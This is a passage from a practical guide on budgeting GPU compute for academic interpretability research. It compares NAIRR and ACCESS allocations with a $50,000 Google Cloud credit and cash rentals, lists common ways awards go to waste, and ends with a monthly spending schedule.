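Many public machines use service units instead of GPU-hours, and each has its own conversion rate. At 32 units per GPU-hour, the rate in NAIRR's worked example, the 2,000 GPU-hours for the Llama study would be 64,000 units.

According to the NAIRR Pilot, compute estimates that lack a measured speed are the most common reason for revisions, and even a ten-minute pilot run helps. Researchers without a GPU for this can apply for a start-up award. The award covers one machine for up to three months, and review takes at most two weeks. If the pilot run takes a month, about five months could pass between the start-up application and the first full-sized run.

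ACCESS, the other NSF programme, requires more evidence for its largest awards. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* allows ten pages for the main document and five for measured speeds, including how well the code scales to more GPUs. Reviewers can reject a request that omits these measurements or doesn't describe the other computers the team can use. They don't judge the science again if another funder's reviewers have already approved it, but most cuts and refusals happen mainly because applicants don't adequately justify the amount they request. The next application period runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027.

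### What a $50,000 credit buys

To compare a credit with cash, researchers need to know how many GPU-hours remain after storage and idle time. If *S* is the cost of storage and *i* is the share of paid time when the GPUs sit idle, then

$$\text{useful hours} = \frac{\text{award} - S}{\text{price per GPU-hour}} \times (1-i)$$

Suppose researchers have $50,000 in Google Cloud credits and keep 20 TB of activations for a year. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* doesn't cover disks, which Google charges for separately. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, storage costs $4,800 and leaves $45,200 for GPUs. Suppose also that the GPUs are idle a quarter of the time, while researchers fix code or look at results.

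Holori's *a3-highgpu-8g* gives Google's on-demand price in January 2026 as $88.49 an hour for eight H100s, or $11.06 each. Google Cloud listed two cheaper options in September and planned to change both prices in November. Flex-start, which starts the machine once Google has room for it, cost $4.79 per GPU-hour. Calendar mode, which reserves eight GPUs for fixed dates, cost $5.20 per GPU-hour.

| How researchers spend $50,000 | Price per H100-hour | Hours paid for | Useful hours |
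|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Google on demand | $11.06 | 4,087 | 3,065 |
| Credit, Google Calendar mode | $5.20 | 8,692 | 6,519 |
| Credit, Google Flex-start | $4.79 | 9,436 | 7,077 |
| Cash, Nebius | $4.50 | 10,044 | 7,533 |
| Cash, RunPod | $2.49 | 18,153 | 13,614 |

The RunPod price comes from Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* for February 2026. It is probably too low now, since H100 prices have risen, and the same index lists Google's H100 at a third of Holori's figure. Nebius is the safer comparison. The credit buys as much compute as about $47,000 in cash would at Nebius if the researchers use Flex-start, but only as much as $23,000 would if they rent on demand. The rental option therefore matters more than whether they have Google's credit or cash to spend at Nebius. Researchers should ask whether the credit covers Flex-start before they accept it or promise a number of runs.

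Calendar mode may provide fewer useful hours than the table suggests, because researchers pay for the whole reservation even if they switch the machine off early. If the machine were idle half the time, they would get about 4,300 useful hours.

### How awards go to waste

Cloud companies limit how many GPUs each customer can run, so a new account with $50,000 in credits may still be unable to start one. Customers have to request a GPU quota from Google, according to *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing*, an independent price list. If approval takes two months after a one-year credit begins, researchers lose a sixth of the time they have to spend it. They should request the quota, and start one machine of the right type, before the credit's term begins. They may also need to plan for partial payments, because Stanford HAI may grant less than the full amount and may split it across several deposits.

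Unused credit disappears on the expiry date, and it is hard to spend it all after a late start. Spending $25,000 on Flex-start in the final month would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, or more than seven H100s running continuously for 30 days. Few groups would have that many useful experiments ready. Underusing a public allocation can also affect the next application, because ACCESS requires researchers who leave much of an award unused to explain why when they apply to renew it.

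Forgotten machines waste money much faster. Eight H100s rented on demand from Google and left on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday cost about $5,600, or 11% of the credit. A spending alert usually only sends an email, which nobody may read until Monday. A program that shuts the machine down after, say, 30 minutes without GPU activity works better. Researchers need to save checkpoints before the shutdown, and they should test the program on a small machine.

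Stored activations cost less per day but can go unnoticed for months. Storing the 171 TB of activations from every layer in the transcoder study would use up a $50,000 credit in less than 15 months, even with no GPU use. Once the credit ends, the company may start charging the researcher's own card. The storage service can usually delete the activations automatically on a set date.

Public machines typically delete files from their fast temporary storage after 7 to 30 days, according to NAIRR Pilot, so researchers can lose a trained dictionary while they are still writing up the results. They need to copy finished work to permanent storage as soon as a run ends.

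Researchers can also end up with code that runs only on the machines of the company that gave them credits. Stanford HAI's preference for projects that make distinctive use of Google Cloud encourages this. The simplest protection is to write the experiment in ordinary PyTorch and put everything specific to Google, such as file locations and job submission, in one short script. Researchers can then run a small job on another company's GPU every few months to check that the code still works there. At the rate assumed earlier, moving the 20 TB of activations elsewhere would cost $1,800, while moving 0.8 TB of trained dictionaries would cost $72, so it makes sense to move the dictionaries and recompute the activations.

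### A spending schedule

The schedule below covers the same $50,000 credit, including storage. Most of the spending comes after the pilot, but the main runs are due to finish three months before the credit expires.

| End of month | Total spent | Checkpoint | If the project misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | $0 | Google has approved the quota and the code runs on one GPU | Ask for a later start date |
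| 1 | $2,500 | Timed runs take no more than 1.5 times the estimate | Recalculate and cut the number of runs |
| 3 | $10,000 | The pilot meets its stopping rule for continuing | Change the question or end the study |
| 6 | $25,000 | Half the main runs are complete | Run more jobs at once or drop the least important |
| 9 | $42,000 | All the main runs are complete | Start no new experiments |
| 11 | $48,000 | Repeat runs are complete and the results have a copy elsewhere | Copy the results before running anything else |
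| 12 | $50,000 or less | All machines are off and the activations are gone | Delete them before the card is charged |

One person should compare the bill with this table every week and have the authority to stop other people's jobs. That person should also record the GPU-hours used by each kind of run, including failed runs. Stanford HAI requires a final report on results and credit use, and the group can use the same records to write it and to calculate the buffer for its next request.
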